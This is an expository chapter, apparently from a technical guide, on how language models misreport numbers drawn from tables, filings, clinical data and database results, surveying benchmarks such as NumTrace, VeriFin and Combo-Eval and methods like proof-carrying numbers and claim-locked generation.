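Code removes mistakes in arithmetic, but it carries out a wrong instruction as exactly as a right one. These three lines of Python all run on the clinic table without an error message:

```
cost.sum() / visits.sum()          # 0.229
(cost / visits).mean()             # 0.227
visits[clinic == "north"].sum()    # 0
```

The first two are the averages from earlier, in thousands of dollars. The third searches for "north", but the table spells it "North", so it matches no rows and has nothing to add up. A model that used this result would report that North had no visits.

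In the tests by Kate and colleagues, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 almost never wrote code that failed to run, so nearly all their errors came from misunderstanding the question or the data. In the hotel data, for instance, the fields "name", "room_name" and "name_without_policy" held different contents.

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in longer analyses by DS-STAR, an AI agent that writes code to analyse files and repeatedly checks its own plan. Of the 580 analyses that scored zero, 405 delivered a normal-looking result with no warning. The most common fault was a wrong scope or selection, such as using the wrong rows, which affected 17.6% of all the results DS-STAR delivered. Wrong transformations, such as badly combined tables, affected 12.4%.

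The researchers then built a system that checks each operation against what it has already observed in the data. If a complete list of a column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada", the system rejects a filter for "United States" and returns the list. With this system, transformation errors fell to 3.7% of delivered results, but scope and selection errors fell only to 15.6%. Scope and selection errors are harder for such a check to catch. If the user wanted Q1 and the code selects Q2, both values exist in the data, so the check has nothing to reject.

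Code helps only if it runs on the real data. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a sequence of identical items into a tool call, and both began to make copying errors after a few hundred items. Distinct records are probably easier to copy, but having the program open the file itself is still safer than giving it numbers the model has retyped.

Li's own system, which also used Python, missed one question out of 100. The question asked it to compare a person's average sleep in two quarters. The averages differed by 0.0012 hours, or about four seconds a night, which was too small to count under the test's rounding rule. Even when code calculates the difference, someone still has to decide how large it must be before a report says that sleep "rose".

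## Units, periods and what a number refers to

The sentence "North spent $103 thousand over the half-year" is false because the period is wrong. The number matches the clinic table, but it is North's cost for Q2 alone.

A number's binding is what links it to the thing it describes. It has five parts, including the period, and the table shows all five for the 103.

| Part | Correct binding | Sentence that gets it wrong |
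|---|---|---|
| Entity | North | "South spent $103 thousand in Q2." |
| Concept | Cost | "North took in $103 thousand in Q2." |
| Period | Q2 | "North spent $103 thousand over the half-year." |
| Unit | Thousands of dollars | "North spent $103 in Q2." |
| Scope | One clinic | "The clinics spent $103 thousand between them in Q2." |

Scope is how much a figure covers, such as one clinic or all of them. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark on company filings, has separate error categories for units, periods, entities and metrics.

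All five sentences would pass a check for whether the number appears in the table, because 103 does. Comparing them with the correct answers would show that they are wrong, but not whether the writer miscopied a digit or misunderstood the number.

Some binding errors come from reading the wrong row or column, but a model can also find the right cell and misread it because part of the cell's meaning is printed elsewhere. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) measured how far figures were from their units in a long financial document that gives amounts in lakh (100,000 rupees) or crore (10 million rupees) and states the unit only in headers. A typical figure was 13 lines below the header that gave its unit, and the furthest was 143 lines below. A system that retrieves a figure without its header can therefore be wrong by a factor of 100, and nothing in the retrieved text would reveal the error.

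### A genuine quotation with the wrong meaning

One possible safeguard is to make the model quote its source. Nandula (2026) tested this in *Show Your Work* with ten small open models and 1,000 questions about filings by large US companies. Each question came with three pages, and the model had to return the value, its scale, the page number and an exact quotation containing the number. A program then checked whether the quotation was on that page.

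Of the 10,000 answers, 944 gave a wrong value and still passed every check. In 57% of these, the digits were right but the scale or unit was wrong. Another 30% used a figure from the correct line but from the wrong period or column, and the remaining 13% reported the wrong item. In one case, the correct line in a Bank of America filing contained four numbers: (1,496), 636, (2,874) and 3,145. Qwen3.5-9B, the most accurate model, answered −2,874, but the figure for the period in question was 3,145.

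Missing unit labels are only a small part of why scale and unit errors are so common. When Nandula excluded 30 questions whose page didn't state the unit, the share of these errors fell from 57% to 54%.

Telling a model which check it had failed and letting it try again raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points. But retrying never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed the checks, and clearly increased it for four models, since a model can satisfy the checker by finding a line that contains its wrong value. More reasoning worked better than retrying. Switching OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from low to high reasoning effort halved the number of wrong answers that passed, from 112 to 56 per 1,000 answers. An AI assistant, not a person, reviewed the sample of test questions, so some of them may be flawed.

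### Scoring the number and its binding separately

Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, tested stronger models on a fixed collection of 2,163 documents from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their benchmark has 540 questions of three kinds:

| Subject | Questions | What the agent must keep straight |
|---|---|---|
| Financial statements of 30 large companies | 120 | Similar items, such as different kinds of debt |
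| Pay that those companies owe executives at a later date | 200 | The plan, the executive and the year |
| Form 13F, on which large investment managers list their shareholdings each quarter | 220 | The unit, later corrections and which firms belong to a group |

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each worked through the same four stages, without web access or other tools:

1. **Retrieve.** The model writes up to six search queries, and each returns five passages.
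2. **Extract.** It quotes every line whose number it needs.
3. **Calculate.** It chooses a scale for each number and a formula for each answer, and ordinary software does the arithmetic.
4. **Write.** It produces a short report with a citation after each number.

A scoring program then gave each number in the report up to three verdicts. The value check tests whether the digits match the cited source or, for a calculated figure, whether it follows from the agent's own inputs. This check ignores factors of 1,000, so 542 and 542,000 count as a match. The binding check covers all five parts. The support check tests whether the source is authoritative and up to date, and whether it supports both the number and its binding.

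A claim that passes the value check but fails the binding check is what Zhu and colleagues call "right number, wrong account". The rate of such errors is

wrong-account rate = (1/*N*) Σ *V*ᵢ(1 − *B*ᵢ)

where *N* is the number of claims the program could score. For claim *i*, *V*ᵢ is 1 if the value check passes and 0 if it fails, and *B*ᵢ does the same for binding. Each term is therefore 1 only for a correctly copied or calculated number with the wrong binding.

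The two pass rates alone don't determine the wrong-account rate. Suppose 90 of 100 claims pass the value check and 90 pass the binding check. If the same ten claims fail both, the wrong-account rate is 0%. If ten claims fail only the value check and ten others fail only the binding check, it is 10%.

### Results for three agents

All percentages in this table are shares of the scored claims.

| Agent | Scored claims | Value correct | Binding correct | Supported | Right number, wrong account |
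|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,454 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 92.4% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,347 | 98.8% | 94.7% | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,568 | 95.2% | 84.6% | 78.1% | 14.9% |

The agents rarely miscopied a number. Wrong-account errors made up 82% of Claude's failing claims, 77% of GPT's and 68% of DeepSeek's.

The scoring rules account for part of that dominance. If an agent's arithmetic was correct but its result differed from the reference answer, the program recorded a wrong concept. This describes 179 of the 394 wrong-account claims, and some of those 179 are wrong answers rather than mislabelled numbers. Excluding all 179 lowers the shares to 72%, 62% and 54%.

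Binding errors were concentrated in a few kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Claude | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | 98.2% | 99.3% | 92.5% |
| Executives' deferred pay | 99.0% | 99.7% | 93.7% |
| One manager's holding of one share | 100% | 100% | 87.8% |
| A manager's three largest holdings | 89.7% | 91.7% | 64.2% |
| Holdings before and after a change of unit | 92.7% | 97.8% | 79.3% |
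| A group's combined holding | 48.5% | 41.9% | 43.0% |

(Percentages show claims with correct binding.)

Some errors on easier questions were subtle. GPT gave ExxonMobil's debt due within a year as $4.89 billion instead of the correct $4.96 billion. The smaller figure was in the same table, but it covered only long-term debt coming due and left out $63 million of bank loans.

A wrong-account claim can still match the correct answer. One agent gave 50% as the limit on a type of deferred pay at Apple in fiscal 2022 but cited the statement for fiscal 2024. The limit was the same in both years. In all, 37 wrong-account claims matched the reference value, so a test that compared only the numbers would have accepted them.

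### 256 shares and $542

One question was how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022, including shares reported by affiliated managers. GPT answered 256, but the correct total was 2,854,645.

GPT found a row in one member firm's Form 13F and copied the 256 exactly, so the value check passed. The binding check failed on entity and scope because the shares belonged to that firm, not to the whole group, and the support check failed because the row didn't give a group total. The error was already visible at extraction, when GPT chose the line to quote.

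To answer correctly, GPT would have had to combine holdings from three filers. The form has a column naming other managers who share each position, and its instructions explain which of those positions count towards a group total. Someone looking only at the row with 256 shares could not work this out.

Group questions made up 11% of the benchmark but produced 44% of the wrong-account claims. In half of those claims, the agent gave one filer's own holding as the group's. Some of these mistakes are hard to notice. Claude, for example, reported that the Prudential group held 23,240,649 Broadcom shares, but that was the holding of one member, Jennison Associates. The group held 28,526,203, so the answer was about 19% too low.

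The other case is a unit error. A table of deferred pay at JPMorgan Chase listed $542, but Claude read the column as thousands of dollars and reported "$0.54 million". The value check passed because the digits matched, but the binding check failed on unit. A reader might well miss this error, because half a million dollars is a more believable amount of deferred pay for a bank executive than $542.

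### When thousands became dollars

The unit for the value of holdings on Form 13F is easy to get wrong because it depends on when the manager files the report, not the quarter it covers. Managers used to report values in thousands of dollars. The SEC's *EDGAR Release 22.4.1* changed the field to the nearest dollar, and the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026) gives the starting date as 3 January 2023.

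Suppose a manager holds 10,000 shares worth $50 each throughout this period:

| Report | Filed | Printed value |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2022 | November 2022 | 500 |
| Q4 2022 | February 2023 | 500000 |
| Q3 2022, corrected | March 2023 | 500000 |

An agent that treats the first two values as being in the same unit will report a thousandfold increase in a holding that didn't change. It can't assume that all 2022 values are in thousands, because the Q4 2022 report and the corrected Q3 report are both in dollars. The benchmark's rows show a filing date but no unit, so the agent has to know or look up which unit applies to that date.

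Dividing the value by the number of shares helps check the unit. The first report implies a price of $0.05 per share, which suggests that its value is in thousands. But filers make mistakes, and Zhu and colleagues found 13 quarterly reports in which share prices implied a different unit from the one in the official rule. Their reference answers follow the rule, which could penalize an agent that noticed the filer's mistake. Even the SEC's guidance still describes the total value as "in thousands" in its answer about corrections.

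Agents can also misread corrections to earlier reports. A restatement replaces the earlier report, while an amendment that adds new holdings supplements it. An agent that confuses the two will either count holdings twice or lose most of them.

Claude and GPT mostly handled the change of unit correctly. Binding was correct for 92.7% of Claude's 41 scored claims and 97.8% of GPT's 45, though these are small samples.

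### How reliable the results are

The agents often lacked the evidence they needed. In a separate test with standard search queries, Zhu and colleagues found that six searches retrieved all the necessary evidence for only 57% of questions, and for only 10% of questions about a manager's three largest holdings. An agent that never saw the other firms' filings couldn't have added up the group's shares. But it could still have reported that its figure covered one firm, so poor retrieval explains the missing total better than it explains the wrong label.

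Claude and GPT declined about 17% to 18% of the requested items, compared with 3.3% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek may have made more errors partly because it attempted more items. The program couldn't score 36.8% of Claude's claims, 20.8% of DeepSeek's and 4.3% of GPT's, mostly because it had no reference data for the cited source. For these reasons, the researchers don't rank the agents.

The scoring program was a large source of error at first. In a sample of 224 of Claude's claims that the program had marked as failures, 172 were scoring errors. Fixing the program raised Claude's binding rate from 70.8% to 93.8% on the same reports. In a new sample, only 2 of 78 failures were scoring errors. The researchers used Claude's reports to find these problems, then applied the fixed program unchanged to the other two agents, so Claude's score may be slightly too high.

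A financial analyst later checked 360 claims against the original filings. Weighted to represent all scored claims, the analyst's judgments gave a binding rate of 88.0%, close to the program's 90.6%. The program passed too many claims about group holdings. The analyst rejected 11 of the 14 it had passed and accepted only one of the 59 it had failed, so the true rates for group questions are probably below the reported 41.9% to 48.5%.

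Those rates also come from only nine usable groups, so the plausible ranges are wide, at 28.6% to 68.1% for Claude, 22.0% to 63.9% for GPT and 28.8% to 58.7% for DeepSeek. Even the top of each range is well below the agents' rates for one manager's holding, so group totals seem to be much harder, though how much harder is uncertain.

### FinGround and VeriFin

The NumTrace scorer needs reference answers prepared in advance, so it can't check a new report. Two other systems can check answers without them.

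*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) splits an answer into claims and sorts them into six types: numerical, temporal, comparative, computational, regulatory and those about an entity's attributes. For a numerical claim, it extracts the value, unit, period and entity and looks for a matching table cell. For a computed figure such as a profit margin, it identifies the formula, finds the inputs and repeats the calculation. It then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable, and rewrites any that isn't supported.

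In a test on answers from older OpenAI models, FinGround's detector had an F1 score of 91.4%. In a test of 50 claims, it caught only 71.4% of false values within 5% of the truth. Binding errors can easily be that small. The ExxonMobil figure, for example, was only 1.3% too low. The single label also doesn't show the cause of an error, since a miscopied digit and a wrong year can both be labelled "contradicted".

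Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, rely on XBRL, a format in which companies tag the numbers in their filings with a concept, period and unit. VeriFin works out which tagged facts and which formula a question requires, without using the answer under test. It then accepts the answer if

|*v̂* − *v*| ≤ *τ*

where *v̂* is the value it calculates, *v* is the answer and *τ* allows for rounding. For Apple's operating expenses in fiscal 2025, it would add $34,550 million for research and $27,601 million for selling and administration, which makes $62,151 million. An agent that answered $57,467 million, the total for 2024, would fail, although that number is printed in the same table. If VeriFin can't establish the facts or the formula, it abstains.

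Across six models and three sets of questions, VeriFin never accepted an answer known to be wrong. On 600 answers from Qwen3-30B, it accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones, while a language model acting as judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones. This result is less certain where VeriFin accepted few answers. In two of the 18 combinations of model and question set, it accepted only ten, so the true accuracy of its accepted answers there could be as low as 69%.

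VeriFin also rejects correct answers, sometimes because of binding errors. It uses a language model to interpret each question, and in one case it compared a correct figure for fiscal 2025 with facts for 2026. On one set of answers from the weaker Qwen2.5-7B, it rejected 73 correct answers and accepted 35. Rejecting a correct answer is usually safer than accepting a wrong one, but someone has to review the rejected answers.

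XBRL tags cover financial statements but not every filing. Zhu and colleagues had to write their own rules for Form 13F and the deferred-pay tables, so a checker that depends on XBRL could not have caught the errors involving the 256 shares or the $542.

### Converting units

When an answer has to be in a different unit from the source, a model must convert the quantity as well as read its unit correctly. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) studied how models compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. The models seemed to weigh the numbers and the units as separate clues, rather than simply converting both quantities to a common scale. Here the clues conflict, because 110 is larger than 1.2 but a metre is longer than a centimetre. Accuracy fell when the two quantities were close.

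Conversion errors often change a number's scale but not its digits. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) found that 265 of 301 wrong answers by Mistral Small 4 on a conversion test were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. In *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026), a model of about 35 billion parameters found the right amounts in a financial statement but gave the result as −1936.82 instead of −19368.16.

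Models may also miss an incorrect conversion in their reasoning steps. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted such errors and found that GPT-4o mini based its answer on a false intermediate value, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large were largely unaffected.

### Laboratory results

This problem is harder in medicine because the conversion factor depends on the substance. *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* gives the factor for converting millimoles per litre (mmol/L) to milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) as 18 for glucose and 11.312 for creatinine, a waste product that doctors measure to assess the kidneys. A program therefore can't convert the unit safely until it has identified the substance.

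Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, give the example of a creatinine level of 134 micromoles per litre being entered into a formula as 134 mg/dL. The correct value is about 1.5 mg/dL, so the number entered is nearly 90 times too high.

They tested models on 940 clinical calculations and had a language model classify the errors. These are the counts for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Unit-conversion errors | Arithmetic errors |
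|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 204 | 426 |
| Writing code | 181 | 91 |
| Looking up the formula | 107 | 318 |
| Both code and lookup | 83 | 74 |

Writing code eliminated most of the arithmetic errors but few of the unit errors, because a program runs the same calculation whether the input is 134 or 1.5. Looking up the formula helped more with units, probably because a full formula specifies the unit of each input. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and newer models should make fewer mistakes. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) found the opposite error in several small models, which still made up conversions for values they had been given.

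Unit errors can persist in hospitals even when no language model is involved. *24-hour urinary total protein quantitative detection for pregnant women* describes a failed unit conversion in a patient's urine test. The laboratory's and hospital's computer systems showed the same result, which ruled out a transmission error but not a mistake made earlier. Laboratory staff didn't realize the figure might be wrong until a week later.

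## Turning database results into sentences

When the data are in a database, a language model usually handles them twice. It first turns the user's question into a query, and once the database has run the query, the model turns the result into a sentence. Suppose the clinic table is in a database and someone asks how many visits South had in Q2. The model might write this in SQL:

```
SELECT visits FROM clinics
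WHERE clinic = 'South' AND quarter = 'Q2';
```

The database returns 301, and the model replies that South had 301 visits in Q2. Either step can go wrong without the other:

| Query | Result | Sentence step | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 301 | Correct | "South had 301 visits in Q2." |
| Correct | 301 | Swaps two digits | "South had 310 visits in Q2." |
| Selects Q1 by mistake | 275 | Copies the result correctly | "South had 275 visits in Q2." |
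| Selects Q1 by mistake | 275 | Swaps two digits | "South had 257 visits in Q2." |

Comparing the reply with the result would show that 310 is wrong, but not that 275 is. The result contains the number 275 without its quarter, so a model given only the question and the result can't detect that the query was wrong.

### Why most evaluations stop at the result

Researchers working on text-to-SQL, the task of turning questions into database queries, mostly grade the query or its result, partly because these are easier to grade than a sentence. Benchmarks come with reference queries or results, which help to decide whether a generated query is right, as *TraceSQL* (2026) points out. A correct sentence can take many forms, so a person or a language model has to read it. *AgentNLQ* (2026) uses a language model as the grader but gives it only the correct and generated tables, with no sentence to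 grade. If the correct result is 71, for example, 72 counts as incorrect and "71, 72" as a partial match.

The other reason is that the last step looks easy. In *Can LLMs Narrate Tabular Data?* (2025), Singh, Sun and colleagues tested that assumption at the software company Oracle.

### Testing the sentence step alone

The NLR-BIRD dataset is based on BIRD, a public collection of questions about databases, each with a correct SQL query. Four professionals described the results of the correct queries for 1,534 questions, either writing the description themselves or improving a language model's draft. The finished dataset has 1,468 of these reference descriptions on 11 subjects, including school records and Formula 1.

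The researchers measured the size of a result as its number of rows plus its number of columns. A single value has size 2, and a result with 8 rows and 2 columns has size 10, although it contains 16 cells. They left out results of size 500 or more.

Four models then narrated results of size 3 or more for 165 questions, and people judged the 660 narrations. To count as correct, a narration had to include everything relevant, add nothing unverifiable and be readable. Every result came from a correct query, so any errors came from turning the results into sentences. The table shows the share of correct narrations.

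| Model | Size 3–9 | Size 10–49 | Size 50–499 | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 62% | 30% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 89% | 83% | 59% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87% | 77% | 57% | 75% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 80% | 60% | 52% | 65% |

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models would probably do better. The last column gives large results more weight than they have in NLR-BIRD, because the sample contains about the same number of results from each of the three size bands. In the full dataset, 907 of the 1,468 results are single values and only 103 have a size of 50 or more. If GPT-4o's accuracy in each band held for the whole dataset, it would correctly narrate about 73% of the results of size 3 or more.

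GPT-4o's 30% for the largest results is partly due to layout. When it narrated a 21-row result about bank clients, it began with one client per line but then spread each client's details over several lines. The settings may also have contributed. Singh and colleagues list a frequency penalty of 1.1, which discourages a model from reusing words, although a long list has to repeat its labels in every entry. They also list a maximum output of 2,000 tokens, which is too few for the longest reference narration (4,931 words).

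### Answers that leave things out

Missing information was the most common fault. Llama 3.1 70B was asked when a set of playing cards came out and gave only one of the three dates in the result. Llama 3.1 405B was asked which set was unavailable outside the United States and named only one of ten. Both questions were worded as if they had a single answer, which may have led the models to give only one.

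A presence check would pass both replies, yet a reader would conclude that there was only one date and only one set.

Other narrations invented content, ignored an order that mattered or left out empty values. GPT-4o reported that a client was "doing well with payments" because the client's status was "A", but nothing in the result explained what "A" meant.

Even plain copying becomes unreliable when a list is long enough. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, asked 11 open models to copy lists of long decimal numbers into a program. When the list had 100 numbers, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b copied all of them correctly in every run. With 300 or 500 numbers, no model produced a complete list in any of 4,400 runs. On average, gpt-oss-120b included 73.9% of the 300 numbers and 35.9% of the 500.

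Its best attempt at 500 numbers contained 271. A limit on output length could explain the shortfall, but Haque and colleagues couldn't confirm this because they had no record of output lengths. The cause matters little to a user, since a program with 271 of the 500 numbers may still run and return a wrong sum.

### Combo-Eval: calling the judge only for doubtful cases

Judging every narration by hand is slow, and using a language model as the judge costs a call each time. Singh and colleagues therefore designed Combo-Eval, which begins with a cheap count of shared words:

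*r* = (words in the reference that also appear in the narration) / (words in the reference)

This score, called ROUGE-1 recall, is low when a narration omits much of the result. Its median was 0.86 for correct narrations and 0.47 for incorrect ones. But the two groups overlapped, and a single cut-off at 0.45 caught only 46.9% of the incorrect narrations. Combo-Eval relies on the score only at the extremes:

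- If *r* is very low, the narration counts as incorrect.
- If *r* is very high, it counts as correct.
- Otherwise, an LLM judge decides.

The researchers chose the cut-offs using GPT-4o's narrations and tested them on the other three models' narrations. Combo-Eval reduced judge calls by 61% compared with sending every narration to the judge. A working system has no reference narration, so they also tried comparing each narration with the user's question and the database result, which reduced calls by only 24%.

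Agreement with people is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect narrations. The last two rows are averages over 15 judge models.

| Method | With a reference narration | With only the question and result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words alone | 69.7 | 68.1 |
| LLM judge alone | 79.9 | 72.6 |
| Combo-Eval | 81.7 | 75.0 |

Weaker judges gained the most from reference narrations. The score for GPT-4.1 nano rose from 75.7 to 82.0, while the score for Llama 3.3 70B, the best judge, fell slightly from 84.6 to 83.9.

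Counting shared words detects omissions better than altered numbers. If a narration of a long list gets one figure wrong, nearly all its words still match the reference, so it could score high enough to pass without being checked by the judge.

### Altered digits in answers about Chicago crime

Ravi Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026) found errors in the simplest case, a result with one number. Their paper, *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, describes an agent that answers questions about 8.6 million crime records from Chicago, using gpt-oss-120b to write both the query and the reply. They tested a simple version and an extended version, which filters out irrelevant questions and retries failed queries. They ran each version on 96 questions, five times with each of four prompts.

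With the longest prompt, 97.9% of the simple version's queries ran without an error, and 91.5% returned the right result, according to a comparison partly judged by an LLM. In every set-up, around four to six queries per run ran without an error but returned the wrong result. For example, one query found 23 districts with no homicides where the reference query found 4. A faithful sentence about that result would still mislead the user, who may have trouble spotting the fault in the query.

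Some replies were wrong even though the query had worked. In one case the query returned 2,158,897 arrests and the reply gave 2,158,806. The researchers then checked all 849 answers where the query result was a single whole number of at least 1,000. Only 399 (47%) repeated the number exactly. A rounded number would also have failed this test.

The 47% is an average of two very different periods:

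| Runs, in the order they took place | Exact copies |
|---|---|
| Simple version, all runs | 82 of 406 (20%) |
| Extended version, earlier runs | 28 of 154 (18%) |
| Extended version, later runs | 289 of 289 (100%) |

Ravi Rao and colleagues did not change the agent's code during the runs. They suggest that the company hosting the model may have changed how it ran, but they have no confirmation. They also tested the versions and most of the prompts one after another, so they can't separate the effect of time from the effects of version and prompt. In the test by Haque and colleagues, the same model copied 100 long decimals perfectly. That was a different task, but it makes a basic inability to copy seem unlikely.

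An error of 91 in more than two million hardly matters for most purposes, but it shows that a correct calculation doesn't guarantee a correct reply. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports a similar problem with very long additions, where a model with a code tool sometimes copied the tool's answer incorrectly.

Ravi Rao and colleagues propose having a program check whether every number in a reply appears in the database result. This check would catch the 2,158,806, but it would reject rounded figures and miss omissions.

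### When the model sees only ten rows

The Chicago agent passes only the first ten rows of a result to the model that writes the reply. The largest reference result had 77 rows, so the model would have had to describe it without 67 of its rows.

How much the row limit matters depends on the question. Ten rows are enough to name the five districts with the most arrests if the query sorts them, but if someone asks for every area that meets a condition, the model can list at most ten. With a limit of three rows, a model adding up the clinic table would report 1,085 visits instead of 1,386 because it wouldn't receive South's Q2 figure. The model can't warn the reader that rows are missing unless the program also passes on the total number of rows.

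The evaluation had a similar limitation. The LLM judge was given at most 20 rows and 700 characters of any result, so it couldn't have detected an omission further down.

A system can reduce the problem by having the database calculate totals before it cuts the rows. The agent in *DataSTORM* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attaches summary statistics to each result, including the most common values in every column and the minimum, maximum, median and mean of numerical columns. The highest value in a numerical column then still reaches the model, even if its row was cut.

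### Checking claims in longer reports

DataSTORM writes research reports from web searches and a database, in this case 1.6 million records of armed conflict and protest. GPT-5 explores the data, and GPT-5.1 drafts the report and checks its sentences against the cited evidence. One of the researchers then inspected 50 numerical claims from 18 finished reports, checking both the query and the sentence:

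| Question | Yes | Unsure | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the query retrieve the right evidence? | 47 (94%) | 3 (6%) | 0 |
| Was the number faithful to the cited result? | 43 (86%) | 2 (4%) | 5 (10%) |

The clear errors were all in the sentences, even though the system had already checked its own draft. Fifty claims is a small sample, so the true share of faithful claims could plausibly be from about 74% to 93%. The person who checked the claims had also helped build the system.

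Two sentences in a report can each be faithful to their own query results but not comparable, because the queries counted different things. Without a step to align its queries, DataSTORM defined "political violence" in two ways that covered different sets of events. It also counted events involving Fano, an armed movement in Ethiopia, by searching two columns in one query and several more in another.

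Liu and colleagues added a step that compares the queries and asks for corrections. GPT-5 judged that, on average across ten topics, the system then defined 55% of repeated concepts consistently, up from 41%, but many inconsistencies remained.

### Having a program insert the numbers

The model doesn't have to copy numbers at all, because the program that ran the query already has them. There are several ways to divide the work:

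| Method | What the model writes | An error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Free rewriting | The whole sentence | "South had 310 visits in Q2." |
| Checked numbers | The sentence, with a tag linking the number to a record | "North had 301 visits in Q2", with a tag for South's record |
| Inserted numbers | The sentence, with a field name where the number should go | "South's visits fell to 301 in Q2." |
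| Fixed claims | Only the text between claims | "South had 275 visits in Q2", if the query selected Q1 |

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a way to check the numbers a model writes against the source data. The model tags a number with the identifier of a record, which contains the correct value along with its entity, period and unit. A separate program compares the number with the value in the record and displays a "verified" mark only if they match. The model can't fake the mark by writing "verified" in its text, and a number without a tag never receives one.

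The data provider or application decides what counts as a match. If the Philippine economy grew by 5.7%, a reply of 6% fails an exact match but passes if the rules allow rounding to whole numbers. Another rule allows different scales, such as thousands. As Solatorio defines it, the numbers must be equal after scaling by a permitted factor, but the sentence doesn't have to state the factor, so "$318" could pass for $318,000. Solatorio also warns that readers may think the mark guarantees the whole sentence, when it covers only the number.

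In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had the model write field names instead of values. For the clinic table, it would write "South had [South.Q2.visits] visits in Q2", and a program would replace the bracketed name with 301. On 20 basketball games, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose the right field more than 99% of the time. Matching the numbers in an ordinary text to fields afterwards found the right field only 35% to 46% of the time, because many fields contain the same number.

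If the model refers to a field that doesn't exist, the program prints "undefined", which happened in at most 4% of outputs in the researchers' tests on biographies and basketball reports. The words around a correct number can also be wrong, as in "fell to 301" when South's visits had risen from 275 to 301.

The field names also let readers hover over a number to see where it came from. In a study with 60 people, this cut the time they needed to check a text by 20% but didn't make them better at finding errors.

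In *Provenance Before Prose*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) had Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro write reports on already computed statistics from brain scans and clinical trials. In one method, the model wrote freely. In another, it picked values for a template and a program put them into sentences. In the "claim-locked" method, a program decided in advance which claims to report, their numbers and direction, and how strongly the text could state them. The model wrote only the linking passages.

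To measure how much the choice of numbers varied, the researchers compared repeated reports on the same data:

overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

*A* and *B* are the sets of numbers in two reports, so an overlap of 100% means both reports contain the same numbers. For the trials, people also checked whether each report preserved the direction of the result, such as an increase or a decrease. The last row leaves out reports with no clear direction.

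| Measure | Free writing | Model fills a template | Claim-locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, brain scans | 32.3% | 61.1% | 98.5% |
| Overlap, trials | 74.7% | 79.5% | 100% |
| Invented statistical results, trials | About 5.9% | About 2.5% | None found |
| Direction reversed, trials | 14 of 117 | 17 of 119 | 0 of 116 |

A template reduced invented results but didn't eliminate them, probably because the model supplied values instead of field names. The template didn't make the model less likely to reverse the direction, and the difference between 14 and 17 reversals is small enough to be chance.

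A sentence can also contain the correct number but overstate what it shows. In one set of brain scans, 10,041 connections differed between people with obesity and people of normal weight. Only 8 still differed after the analysis adjusted for body mass index, the measure that defined the two groups. A template can print 10,041 correctly but present the differences as an effect of obesity separate from body mass index. The claim-locked method links the two figures and forbids that wording.

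The claim-locked program's perfect score on direction is less impressive than it looks, because the program copied the correct direction from the data it received straight into the report. The other methods received the same information but relied on the model to preserve it. Someone also has to define the permitted claims and risky wordings for each new subject. Fan and colleagues point out that the program will repeat any mistake in the analysis it receives, so a report can be the same every time and still be wrong.

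## Automatic metrics of faithfulness

Researchers who compare systems may have thousands of generated sentences to check against the data. Automatic metrics score these sentences without a human reader. A reference-based metric compares each sentence with one that a person wrote about the same data, while a source-grounded metric compares it with the data itself.

### Counting shared words

BLEU and ROUGE, the best-known reference-based metrics, count the words and phrases that two texts share. Suppose a person wrote the first of these sentences about the clinic table and a model wrote the second:

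- Reference: "North recorded 398 visits in Q2, down from 412."
- Candidate: "North recorded 412 visits in Q2, down from 398."

The candidate is false because it swaps the two figures. It also doesn't make sense, because 412 is not down from 398. It still passes a presence check, since both numbers are in the table.

ROUGE-1 counts single words. Combo-Eval relies on its recall score. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) also defines precision, the share of the candidate's words that appear in the reference, and F1, which combines precision and recall. Both sentences consist of the same nine words, so all three scores are a perfect 1, and Combo-Eval would accept the false sentence without calling its judge.

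Other versions take some account of word order. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. BLEU combines runs of one to four words, called n-grams:

BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*ₙ is the share of the candidate's *n*-word runs that also occur in the reference, and BP is a penalty for candidates that are too short. The two sentences are equally long, so there is no penalty and BLEU is (9/9 × 5/8 × 3/7 × 2/6)^(1/4) = 0.55.

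That score looks less poor when compared with the score of a true sentence in different words, such as "Visits at North fell from 412 in Q1 to 398 in Q2."

| Metric | Numbers swapped (false) | Reworded (true) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
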